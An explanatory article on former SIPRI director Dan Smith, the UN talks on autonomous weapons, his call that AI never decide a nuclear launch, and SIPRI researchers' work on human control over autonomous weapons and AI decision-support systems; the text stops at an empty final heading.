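# Dan Smith and SIPRI on autonomous weapons and international rules for military AI

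## Who is Dan Smith, and what are the UN talks on autonomous weapons about?

Dan Smith is a British peace researcher who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 2015 to 2025. In those years, SIPRI's researchers became regular contributors to the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. States began the talks in 2014 and have not agreed on whether such weapons need their own rules. Smith has published little on AI, and most of that is about nuclear weapons. His colleagues wrote the detailed work on autonomous weapons.

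### Smith's career

Smith (born 1951) came to research from the peace movement. He studied English literature at Cambridge, graduated in 1973 and went to work for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Britain's main movement against nuclear weapons. He became its general secretary that autumn, at 22. He left in January 1976 to do research full-time, but stayed active in the campaign and was its vice-chair from 1984 to 1987.

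Smith directed the International Peace Research Institute in Oslo from 1993 to 2001, where he added dialogue projects in the Balkans and Cyprus to its academic work. He then led International Alert, a London-based peacebuilding organisation, from 2003 to 2015. Its staff grew in that time from fewer than 100 to more than 200, with nearly all of the growth outside London. He also chaired the advisory group of the UN Peacebuilding Fund in 2010–11.

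He became SIPRI's director on 1 September 2015. SIPRI's *Statutes* allow the Governing Board to appoint a director for up to five years and renew the appointment once, so Smith served the maximum time. SIPRI (2025) announced in March that Karim Haggag, a former Egyptian diplomat then teaching at the American University in Cairo, would succeed him. Haggag became the institute's tenth director on 8 September 2025.

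Smith still lives in Stockholm and works as an independent consultant. He is a non-resident Senior Fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva. UNIDIR's profile *Dan Smith* lists his current interests as mediation, ecological security, geopolitics, the new arms race, and the regional politics of the Middle East and Northeast Asia. He is also a visiting professor at Nagasaki University, according to the Doha Forum's speaker page *Dan Smith*. Neither page lists AI among his interests. SIPRI's page on its former director, *Dan Smith*, doesn't include AI among his subjects either, though they range from nationalism and the ethics of intervention to climate change and insecurity. His remarks on AI are best read as those of a generalist on war and peace with a long history in nuclear disarmament.

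### SIPRI and its work on AI

The Swedish Parliament founded SIPRI in 1966 to study conflict, armaments and disarmament. The institute has around 100 people and works from open sources. Outside the field, it is best known for its yearly figures on military spending, arms transfers and nuclear warheads. The Swedish government provides a substantial part of its income through an annual grant and appoints the members of its Governing Board, which decides the important matters. The director heads the institute, decides everything else, and attends board meetings without a vote.

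In the strategy that Smith and the board adopted in May 2024, SIPRI described itself as "neither a government agency nor a consultancy company" (SIPRI, 2024). Sweden has its own delegation at the Geneva talks, so an outsider could easily mistake SIPRI's researchers for part of Swedish diplomacy. SIPRI also acknowledged in the strategy that Sweden's entry into NATO might lead some audiences to doubt the institute's impartiality.

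SIPRI became interested in autonomous weapons shortly before Smith became its director. Its Yearbook discussed their regulation in the 2014 edition and has done so every year since 2017. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist who has written much of SIPRI's work on the subject, joined in 2014. In 2016 he presented a paper on the spread of autonomy in military systems at one of the first UN expert meetings. According to SIPRI's *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, he has since presented several times to the UN group that handles the issue.

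The work then broadened. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2023* (2024) records three steps from early 2023. In February SIPRI took part in the first intergovernmental summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. In March it published a report by Laura Bruun, Marta Bo and Netta Goussac on what the law of war permits, prohibits and requires regarding autonomous weapons. In April it began a three-year project with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs on the risks to peace from civilian AI research. Today Boulanin directs a separate Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence*, the page for this line of research, lists six researchers, five of them in that programme, a small team even by the institute's standards.

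It is hard to say how much of this was Smith's doing. Stefan Löfven, the former Swedish prime minister who chairs the board, credited him with widening the research agenda to include emerging technologies, but did so in a farewell tribute. Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, attributes the new programmes on AI, autonomous weapons, quantum technology, cyberspace and outer space to the institute's response to the past decade, and credits no individual. The director does influence such choices, since he chairs the staff body that prepares the research plans. The dates suggest that Smith inherited the subject and that SIPRI expanded its work on it while he was director.

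### Who speaks for SIPRI

In its media policy, SIPRI (2025) asks staff to avoid the phrase "SIPRI says", which newspapers often use. "SIPRI data shows" is acceptable. The institute presents facts and figures but "does not hold institutional views or opinions", and its experts are free to present their own results. SourceWatch's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute* also quotes a disclaimer that the Governing Board is not responsible for the views in the institute's publications.

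SIPRI's people can still make recommendations. The institute's 2024 strategy lists policy proposals among its intended outputs, alongside data and analysis. These proposals represent the views of the people who sign them. For example, SIPRI's publications list credits *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (September 2025) to Alexander Blanchard and Netta Goussac. Smith was director until that month, but that does not mean he agrees with their argument or that they have to share his opinions.

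The SIPRI Yearbook, the institute's annual survey of armaments, disarmament and security, is divided in the same way. The director writes and signs the opening chapter, which is an essay by one well-informed person drawing on the institute's material. Haggag's chapter in the 2026 edition is a selective overview that draws on the chapters after it and then sets out his own ideas for the future of peace research. Smith's last opening chapter, in the 2025 edition, was called "International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge". Other authors write the specialist chapters. In the 2026 edition, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) cover the year's diplomacy on autonomous weapons in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

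The press tends not to distinguish between Smith and SIPRI. NE Herald's news item on the 2025 Yearbook, *New study shows use of AI enhances nuclear conflict risk*, attributes to SIPRI a warning from Smith's introduction that AI makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

According to Bruun and her co-authors, the usual description of an autonomous weapon is one that, after someone has switched it on, can identify a target, select it and attack it with no further human involvement. Navies have had such weapons for decades. Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun that dates from the 1970s, protects ships against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its radar searches the sky, its computer ranks approaching objects by threat, and the gun fires, checks the result and turns to the next target. The crew decides when to switch it on and can stop it, but nobody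 approves individual shots, because a missile flying just above the waves leaves only seconds to react.

An autonomous weapon does not need AI in the modern sense, since fixed rules about speed and heading are enough for Goalkeeper's task. Calling a weapon autonomous also does not imply that anything is wrong with it. Goalkeeper shoots at missiles and aircraft, usually over open water, with its crew standing by. A weapon that searched a town for several hours for vehicles matching a stored profile would have the same basic functions but raise far harder questions.

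A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person selects the target and triggers the attack, even if the aircraft can fly itself. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 can take off, cruise and land by itself, but a crew on the ground watches the video, chooses the target and releases the weapon. Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose an operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres after jamming has cut the radio link. The drone is still outside the definition, because a person picked that vehicle. It would fall within the definition if the software were allowed to switch to another vehicle after losing the first.

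AI decision-support systems analyse data such as satellite images, intercepted calls and drone footage, and recommend targets or courses of action to a person, who formally makes the decision. The software does not fire weapons itself, but an officer who approves its suggestions in a few seconds each may add very little judgement of his own, so many of the worries about autonomous weapons also apply to these systems. The Geneva talks are not officially about them. Bruun and her co-authors describe a second line of diplomacy on military AI in general, which has gathered pace since 2023 in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a series of summits that began in The Hague.

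States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, even after a decade of discussion. One dispute is over the word "lethal", which is in the official title of the talks. Those who want to remove it argue that lethality depends on how a weapon is used, not on the weapon itself, and that keeping the word could leave a loophole for systems that only injure people or destroy objects. Another dispute is over whether the definition should require a system to "identify" targets as well as select and engage them, which would narrow the range of weapons covered. Supporters of this wording fear that without it the talks would extend to guided missiles. Critics reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues think that in these seemingly technical arguments, states are contesting which of their own weapons a future agreement would cover.

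### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and opened for signature in 1981. It is a framework treaty. The main text deals with scope, membership and amendment and restricts no weapon by itself. The restrictions are in separate protocols, and a state joins by accepting the convention and at least two of them. There are five:

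- weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect
- landmines and booby traps
- incendiary weapons
- blinding lasers
- the clearance of unexploded munitions after a war

Campaigners against autonomous weapons like to cite the 1995 laser protocol, because states agreed to it before any army had used such lasers on a battlefield.

Decisions are made by consensus, so a single participating state can block a proposal by objecting. The rule applies at every stage. An expert group must agree on what to recommend, then the parties must agree to open negotiations, and finally they must agree on the text. A finished protocol takes effect once twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. A government can therefore block a protocol that it would never have had to join. The advantage of this arrangement is that the main military powers take part in the talks, and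 any text they let through has at least their tacit consent.

All UN members sit in the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, but its resolutions do not create binding law on weapons. It can also discuss a wider range of issues than the CCW talks, which keep mainly to the law of war. Its consultations in New York in May 2025, attended by 96 states, also covered police use of autonomous weapons and the danger of armed groups acquiring them.

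In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged countries to adopt national moratoria on what he called lethal autonomous robotics, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November the CCW's members put autonomous weapons on their agenda. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group's members are state delegations, many led by diplomats. Outside bodies such as SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross can speak and submit papers but have no part in the decisions.

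From 2024 to 2026, the GGE's task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the result would be a binding treaty or a political declaration. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. Its five parts cover the description of the weapons, the application of the law of war, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to help states comply, and accountability. The group spent ten days on the text in 2025. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the 128 participating states decided in November 2026 to spend two more years drafting an instrument.

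The GGE has not agreed on whether existing international humanitarian law is enough for autonomous weapons, though it agreed years ago that the law applies to them and that responsibility stays with humans. This law governs conduct in armed conflict and rests chiefly on the Geneva Conventions, their additional protocols and custom. Those who plan and carry out attacks must distinguish civilians from combatants, take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Many states must also check whether each new weapon is legal before they field it.

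Opponents of new rules argue that existing law already covers every weapon. An army may not use a system that it cannot use without hitting civilians indiscriminately, whatever its technology, so states only need to apply the rules with care. Supporters of new rules point to how the existing duties work in practice. Someone has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a particular situation, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or who will be nearby. That judgement therefore has to come earlier and rest on less information. Existing law does not specify how early is too early, or how much of the task a person may leave to the machine.

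## What has Dan Smith himself said about AI and weapons?

Smith has taken no known public position on whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own. Nearly everything he is known to have said about AI dates from June 2025, three months before he left SIPRI, and concerns nuclear weapons. It consists of three paragraphs in the SIPRI Yearbook and a few sentences in an interview with the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). He worries that AI will speed up decisions in a crisis until nobody has time to catch a mistake, and he wants a firm rule that AI must never decide to launch nuclear weapons.

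### How much there is

In 2019 the German peace organisation forumZFD interviewed Smith at length about trends in arms and conflict. He talked about military spending, the arms trade, climate change and the security problems of societies that depend on computer networks. He thought governments could solve those security problems only by working together. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned AI or autonomous weapons.

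His colleagues were already working on AI and nuclear weapons by then. The same year, fourteen experts from the Euro-Atlantic region, including Boulanin, Amadae and Avin, discussed in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* how machine learning and autonomy might feed an arms race between nuclear-armed states. In February 2020, Smith co-chaired a SIPRI roundtable on the subject at the Munich Security Conference. Participants discussed whether AI would help weaker nuclear states catch up or strong ones dominate, and whether it could make accidental nuclear use less likely. SIPRI published a short summary of the event that did not quote Smith.

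His 2025 Yearbook chapter does not mention autonomous weapons. The DW article based on his interview refers to "killer robots", but in a sentence by the reporter, Helen Whittle, who observes that people have long discussed AI in connection with such weapons and much less with nuclear ones. No remark on the subject from after he left SIPRI has surfaced. He may well have commented in passing somewhere, since he wrote the Yearbook's opening chapter for about a decade and often spoke to journalists. But there is currently no fair basis for citing him for or against a treaty on autonomous weapons.

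### The argument in the 2025 Yearbook

Smith (2025), in *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*, argues that a new nuclear arms race is under way and will probably bring more varied and more serious risks than the last one. He expects states to compete over technology more than over numbers of warheads. He gives two examples before discussing AI. Quantum sensors may make it easier to find submarines, which nuclear powers rely on because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. Missile defence, if it ever worked well enough, would let a state attack without fearing a counterattack. Either would weaken the threat of retaliation on which deterrence rests.

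Smith writes that AI could help arms control because it can handle huge amounts of data quickly, which would make states better able to monitor whether others are keeping an agreement. But he argues that the same speed is dangerous in a crisis, because as new technologies accelerate decisions, a war could start through miscommunication, misunderstanding or a technical accident. He therefore warns against the "careless adoption" of AI.

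He relies on two SIPRI publications for that warning. The older is a 2020 report by Boulanin and others. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's press release for the report, says they thought that competition in military AI and its premature adoption in nuclear forces could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. The other is a 2024 SIPRI background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh, a researcher on nuclear weapons. He expects AI to affect missile early warning, surveillance and the communications through which leaders command nuclear forces, but adds that technical and logistical obstacles may slow its adoption. Smith leaves out these obstacles, so his version sounds more urgent than Chernavskikh's paper.

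Smith sees no credible circumstances in which starting a nuclear war would be rational, even for a state that is losing a conventional war or believes it has a decisive technological lead. He therefore fears a nuclear war that nobody intends, in which a technical fault and a human error coincide at a time of hostility and suspicion. Speed matters so much to him because, although extra minutes would make little difference to a government determined to attack, they may be all that allows people to discover that an alarm is false.

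Smith has good grounds for saying that AI could shorten decisions, but he doesn't show that it must. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and AI does not change that. If software can assess a warning in seconds instead of minutes, a president could have more time to think. Smith's conclusion follows only if armed forces use the time they save to act sooner, perhaps because they expect their opponents to do so. He refers to "the emphasis on speed" but does not explain why armed forces would put speed ahead of caution.

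### The Petrov case

Smith's main evidence is an incident from September 1983, when relations between Moscow and Washington were at their worst in years. On 1 September, Soviet air defence had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into restricted airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On the night of 25–26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, which monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

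Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he had reasons to doubt it. The system was new, and he did not fully trust its software. An attack with only five missiles also made no sense to him, since the United States had reason to fire as many as possible at once and destroy the Soviet forces before they could respond. In the account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians also told him that they could not find the missiles on radar or through their telescopes. He reported a false alarm by telephone and waited, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

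Smith writes that humanity was "saved from nuclear catastrophe" that night, but he is less certain about what would have happened if Petrov had believed the data. Petrov would have passed it up the line, and his superiors might have decided to retaliate, "though there is no certainty either way". Petrov could not have launched anything himself. He was one of several checks, though an early one, and everyone above him would have had less time to decide.

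Smith then asks whether future Petrovs and their superiors will have the time and opportunity to decide, and whether they will have a place in the process at all. A person might still make the decision but have only seconds to do so, or software might make it instead. Smith cites Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who had written about unchecked AI and nuclear war a few weeks earlier.

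The 1983 case supports the first worry better than Smith's short retelling suggests, because Petrov needed both time and a separate source, radar, to check the satellite warning against. A modern system might merge satellite, radar and other data into a single assessment, such as "attack, 98 per cent likely". Even with ten minutes to spare, an officer would find it hard to object, because he couldn't see that the radar had detected nothing. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise identifies the key risk as a model making the wrong decision when its operators lack the time or information to challenge it.

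The case is less clear on the second worry. The machine that failed in 1983 was not AI in today's sense, and a better one might have correctly identified the reflections. People are not reliably cautious either. The commanders who ordered the attack on the Korean airliner that same month, in the same atmosphere of suspicion, made the wrong decision. We cannot tell from one officer's good judgement on one night whether people or software make fewer mistakes with warnings overall, but it does show the value of having somebody who can doubt the system and has other evidence to go on.

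### The red line

In the Yearbook chapter, Smith suggests hotlines, greater transparency, better-trained diplomats and agreements such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but he makes no proposal about AI. In DW's *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race*, published on 16 June 2025, the day the Yearbook came out, he calls for a red line: "the decision on nuclear launch cannot be made by artificial intelligence". He thought probably all political and military leaders would agree. He also said the coming arms race would be "as much about the software as about the hardware", and asked who would play the part of Petrov in a world of AI.

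In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said so together. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Biden–Xi statement was a political declaration, not a treaty, and it provided no means of checking compliance. Checking would be hard in any case, because although inspectors can count missile silos, they can't tell from outside whether an officer or a program evaluates the warnings, and a state could change its software after they left. AI was on the agenda again when the two countries' presidents met in September 2026. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) examines the progress at that summit and makes recommendations for the dialogue to follow.

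Smith's rule does not cover his own example, because Petrov had to decide whether a warning was true, not whether to launch. A state could replace every officer in his position with software, leave the final order to the president, and still keep to the red line. The president would then be relying on an assessment that no person had checked. To keep people in Petrov's role, a rule would have to cover the assessment of warnings as well as the launch order, and Smith has not proposed one that does.

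### The "doomsday" quotation

The most widely quoted remark attributed to Smith on this subject is more dramatic. NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* (2025), dated 18 June, quotes him as warning that we would be approaching "true doomsday scenarios" if AI ever took over the launch decision completely, and credits the sentence to his Yearbook introduction. Mukherjee (2025) did the same that day for NewsX, another Indian channel. Two days later, Cooper repeated the quotation on the British site LADbible, alongside sentences that Smith did write.

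The sentence is in neither his chapter nor the press release, SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025). NDTV also quotes him on "warning signs" of an arms race at an unstable moment, a line that is also in neither text. Smith may have said both things to a news agency whose name was dropped as the story spread, which would explain how several outlets had the same words within days. Or the lines may come from an earlier draft, since the press release quotes his chapter in slightly different words from the published ones. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The sentence is close enough to what he told DW that it may be genuine, but the DW interview is the safer source for his view.

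### Would any leader hand over the decision?

One objection to the red line is that nobody intends to do what it forbids. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders will continue to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and cites the Biden–Xi statement and American law in support. In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Leaders have an obvious motive to keep this power, since a machine that could start a war without them would threaten them too. Known current practice is consistent with the objection. According to the 2026 SIPRI Yearbook, as reported by the Pakistani newspaper The News (2026), the role of AI in nuclear command is uncertain but believed to be limited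 to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring.

History only partly supports the objection. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the one that entered service left the last step to a few duty officers in a bunker, who would act if they lost contact with the leadership and sensors registered nuclear explosions. So even a government that feared sudden destruction kept people in the process, though it had seriously considered removing them and those it kept were far from the political leadership. A state that believed its leaders might not survive the first minutes of a war could again be tempted to remove people from the process.

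Adopting a rule against something nobody plans also requires little sacrifice, and agreement may be easier before anybody has such a system to defend. The red line therefore still makes sense as a precaution. The objection is stronger against the claim that the rule would greatly reduce today's risk, but Smith didn't claim that. When he said that probably all leaders would agree, he more or less conceded that the rule would change little at present. The objection doesn't affect his Petrov question, because leaders who would never give up the launch order may be quite willing to let software filter the warnings that reach them.

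### AI outside the nuclear arsenal

Smith's colleagues Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer raise a more serious difficulty. In a paper for SIPRI (2025) published in the same month as his chapter, they argue that military AI can affect nuclear escalation in several ways, even when no state puts it into a nuclear weapon system.

Non-nuclear uses of AI may shorten the time for decisions and so make miscalculation more likely in a crisis. The gap in Smith's argument is easier to fill here, because a conventional battle has no fixed half-hour timescale. If one side can find and strike targets within minutes, the other has to react as quickly or lose its forces.

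An AI decision-support system may also bias a commander towards acting, especially if it doesn't show how it reached its recommendation. For example, the software might propose an immediate strike on a command post that, unknown to the commander, also controls nuclear missiles. The commander sees a target and a confidence score, but not the weak evidence behind them. Even though the strike is conventional and a person approves it, the government under attack could see it as the start of an attempt to disarm the country.

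The last route involves autonomous weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn about autonomy in systems with "counterforce potential", meaning systems that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. One example would be a fleet of underwater drones that could follow missile submarines for weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a state that doubts whether its nuclear forces would survive has more reason to strike first in a crisis, or to build more weapons beforehand. Smith makes almost the same point about quantum sensors and submarines, but he does not extend it to autonomous weapons.

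Launch rules don't address these risks, because software could accelerate a crisis or distort a decision even if a president kept sole control of the nuclear arsenal. Conventional fighting can create nuclear danger even without AI. After the clashes between India and Pakistan in early 2025, Matt Korda, who works on nuclear forces for SIPRI, said in the institute's Yearbook press release that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. It is reasonable to fear that faster targeting would leave less time to calm such a situation. But there is no known case of AI bringing two states close to nuclear war, and Chernavskikh and Palayer leave open whether these uses of AI create new risks or worsen old ones.

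This strengthens Smith's general claim about speed, because the claim applies to more than nuclear systems, but his red line would be only a small part of what is needed. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no dedicated framework exists for AI in nuclear systems and that current initiatives concentrate on keeping human control. They want states to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop", which requires only that a person take part somewhere, and set clear guidelines on how far and in what ways AI may enter these systems. Such guidelines could cover decisions by warning officers like Petrov as well as those by the president. They might require that an officer see the radar data separately from the satellite warning and have the authority to call the alarm false.

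## What does human control require, according to SIPRI's researchers?

The SIPRI researchers who have written most about autonomous weapons think people control such a weapon only if they can reasonably foresee what it will do and limit its effects. A stop button is rarely enough to give them that control. The researchers also want people to limit the weapon's targets, area and running time before switching it on, and to keep civilians out of its way.

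### What weapons could already do in 2017

For *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Boulanin and Verbruggen spent a year recording what military systems could do by themselves. Their dataset held 381 systems that twelve large arms-producing countries had built or were developing. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and 11 were unclear. Boulanin and Verbruggen included unarmed robots partly because a state could arm them later.

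They worked from company websites, trade guides, press reports, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system but often could not, and they colour-coded each entry by reliability. They left out guided munitions, which would have needed a separate study. The figures therefore describe a large sample rather than everything in the world's arsenals.

Autonomy was most common in movement. In 277 systems, software could do things like follow a soldier, fly a set route or land. In 154, it did some part of the targeting:

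- 50 systems helped an operator who still decided whether to fire.
- 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement.
- 24 only passed on information about targets, and all but one of them were definitely unarmed.
- For the remaining 31, public sources did not show whether they could attack by themselves.

Most of the 49 were supervised defences, such as Goalkeeper, that protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. The exception was the loitering weapon, the only offensive type known to find and attack targets by itself. It circled over an area while searching for a target, and people fixed its flight time, area and target categories in advance.

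The recognition software was crude. As it had since the 1970s, it identified targets by comparing sensor data with stored signatures, such as a tank's shape and height or a submarine's sound. Bad weather and cluttered backgrounds caused many more false detections. Robotic sentry guns could recognise a person but could not tell a soldier from a civilian, and no system could tell whether civilians were around its target.

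So people still controlled these weapons, but they made many of the important decisions earlier, when they chose the signatures, the area and the mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised diplomats to stop debating "full" autonomy and look at how autonomy in each function, such as steering or choosing targets, changes human control.

It is no longer safe to assume that autonomous weapons will mostly defend ships against missiles. Sari (2026) writes that machine learning is helping weapons recognise targets in less predictable surroundings, and expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target and more environments. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons have become "a battlefield reality" in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

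### Three kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) tries to explain what human control would mean in practice. SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross ran the project. At a 2019 workshop in Stockholm, experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Smith signed the preface, which may be the closest he has come to a statement on these weapons. The preface describes human control as a fundamental issue and a possible basis for international limits, but leaves the choice of policy to states.

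Boulanin said in a SIPRI press release (2020) that autonomous weapons are "triggered by the environment". Their users therefore cannot be sure what the weapons will hit, which causes legal, ethical and operational problems.

Legally, weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires a value judgement that sensor data cannot settle, and that judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. Ethically, some people object mainly to the danger to civilians. Others object to the process, because a weapon that fires whenever the data match a profile cannot show mercy, even to an enemy soldier it could lawfully kill. Commanders also have practical worries, because an unpredictable weapon may hit their own troops, attack a decoy or disrupt the wider plan.

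Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of control, which they expect armies to combine in nearly every case. In one, the user restricts the weapon itself by limiting its target types, area, running time and explosive effect, and by having it shut down if something goes wrong. These limits make its effects easier to foresee, which helps with the legal problem and protects friendly troops. A ban on human targets would also address part of the ethical objection. But limits on target type work best for things that are military by nature, such as warships, because something like a bridge may be a lawful target for only part of a day.

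Militaries can also control the weapon's surroundings. They can declare an exclusion zone at sea, put up barriers and warning signs on land, or use the weapon only where there are no civilians. These measures directly reduce the danger to civilians and can also keep friendly forces away, but they do little to address the objection to machines killing soldiers. They can also fail badly, as they did with landmines, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of autonomous weapon. Fences and signs didn't keep civilians safe from landmines, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

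The remaining kind of control is supervision by someone who can intervene. The law requires attackers to call off an attack if they discover that the target is civilian, and a supervisor can do this after the weapon is in the air. A supervisor can also spare someone, or handle a situation the programmers did not foresee.

However, people are poor supervisors of machines. They trust a reliable system too much and stop checking it, or they distrust one that has given false alarms and ignore it when it is right. They may also know too little about what is happening to take over in an emergency. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence systems in Iraq were involved in two friendly-fire incidents. The commander responsible for them described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

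More staff can help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer, so one drone with one payload would need three people, and five such drones would need eleven. An army that buys autonomous weapons to save on staff may be reluctant to accept this.

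### An invented example

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that has been firing from the edge of a town. The army has a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and dives when its software finds a match.

In the first plan, the commander launches the munition at five in the morning and lets it search 400 square kilometres for four hours, for any heavy military vehicle. It may strike in an empty field at ten past five or on a street next to a busy market at ten to nine, and the commander cannot know which. If the software also mistakes certain civilian trucks for military ones, and there is one such truck for every 20 square kilometres, the munition could attack any of about 20 civilian trucks at any moment.

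In the second plan, the commander adds four limits.

| Limit | What it changes | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 square kilometres instead of 400 | The area contains 0.2 lookalike trucks on average, and a drone can film all of it before the launch | The launcher may be next to a house |
| 10 minutes instead of 4 hours | What the commander saw before the launch is probably still true | A bus can arrive within 10 minutes |
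| One model of rocket launcher instead of any heavy vehicle | A correct match is a piece of military equipment | The software may mistake a crane for the launcher, or the crew may be surrendering |
| A video and abort link | An operator can stop the attack if someone walks up to the target | The enemy may jam the link, or the operator may notice too late |

The limits on area, time and target type still work if the link fails, but only the link helps the army respond to unexpected events. The army could reduce the remaining risk by programming the munition to fly to an empty field and destroy itself if it loses the signal. It would also have to accept that the launcher may drive away before the ten minutes are up.

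### What the law already demands

The law of war places its duties on people, however advanced the weapon is. Boulanin and colleagues therefore conclude that the user of an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain about its effects and able to limit them.

They disagree with some other lawyers about when an attack begins. They think it begins when the user activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. In the first plan above, the commander would have to judge the likely civilian harm across 400 square kilometres and four hours, all at once. I doubt anyone could do that responsibly. On another reading, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The judgement would then concern one vehicle in one place, but there might be nobody watching to make it.

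Experts at the 2019 workshop disagreed about whether better technology could reduce the need for human control. Some thought that technology was the only limit, so a sufficiently advanced weapon could take over more tasks and need less control during an attack. Others thought that the law requires human judgement in each attack, whatever the weapon can do. Both groups accepted that today's users need all three kinds of control.

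SIPRI then published three legal reports. Boulanin, Goussac and Bruun wrote the first, published in 2021. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin wrote *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), and Bruun, Bo and Goussac wrote *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023).

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, draw on the last two to describe the state of the legal debate. There is broad agreement that people may use automated tools to inform and carry out parts of the judgements the law requires, but may not rely on them without limit. States and experts still dispute how much reliance is too much.

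The 2022 report is also relevant to what lawyers call the problem of many hands. An engineer may have written the target profile, a planner chosen the area, and an operator watched the screen. If the weapon then kills civilians, each may have made only a small part of the mistake. States have a duty to investigate and suppress violations, which is harder when nobody can explain why the software chose its target.

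### When software only advises

Blanchard and Bruun base their comparison on the difference between autonomous weapons, which carry out targeting decisions, and AI decision-support systems, which inform such decisions. The weapons operate during the attack, while decision-support software can be used much earlier, when staff draw up target lists, and afterwards, when they assess the damage.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms nobody until a person acts on it. That person is supposed to catch the mistake, but people tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, and the software also lets them approve more attacks in less time. Blanchard and Bruun warn that in the worst case the software in effect becomes an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively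 approves what it recommends. They mention Habsora, a system that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets quickly while a person formally authorises each strike.

The same equipment can belong to either category. A Patriot crew can approve each shot in manual mode or let the system fire by itself in automatic mode. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest looking at who can authorise what, and how closely the software is connected to a weapon. The distinction still matters, because limiting flight time does not fix a bad target list. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) similarly argues that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another.

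Operators also have to understand the software well enough to question it. Armed forces that lack this expertise may depend on the supplier's advice even during operations, as Bruun and Bo note in SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026).

### The school in Minab

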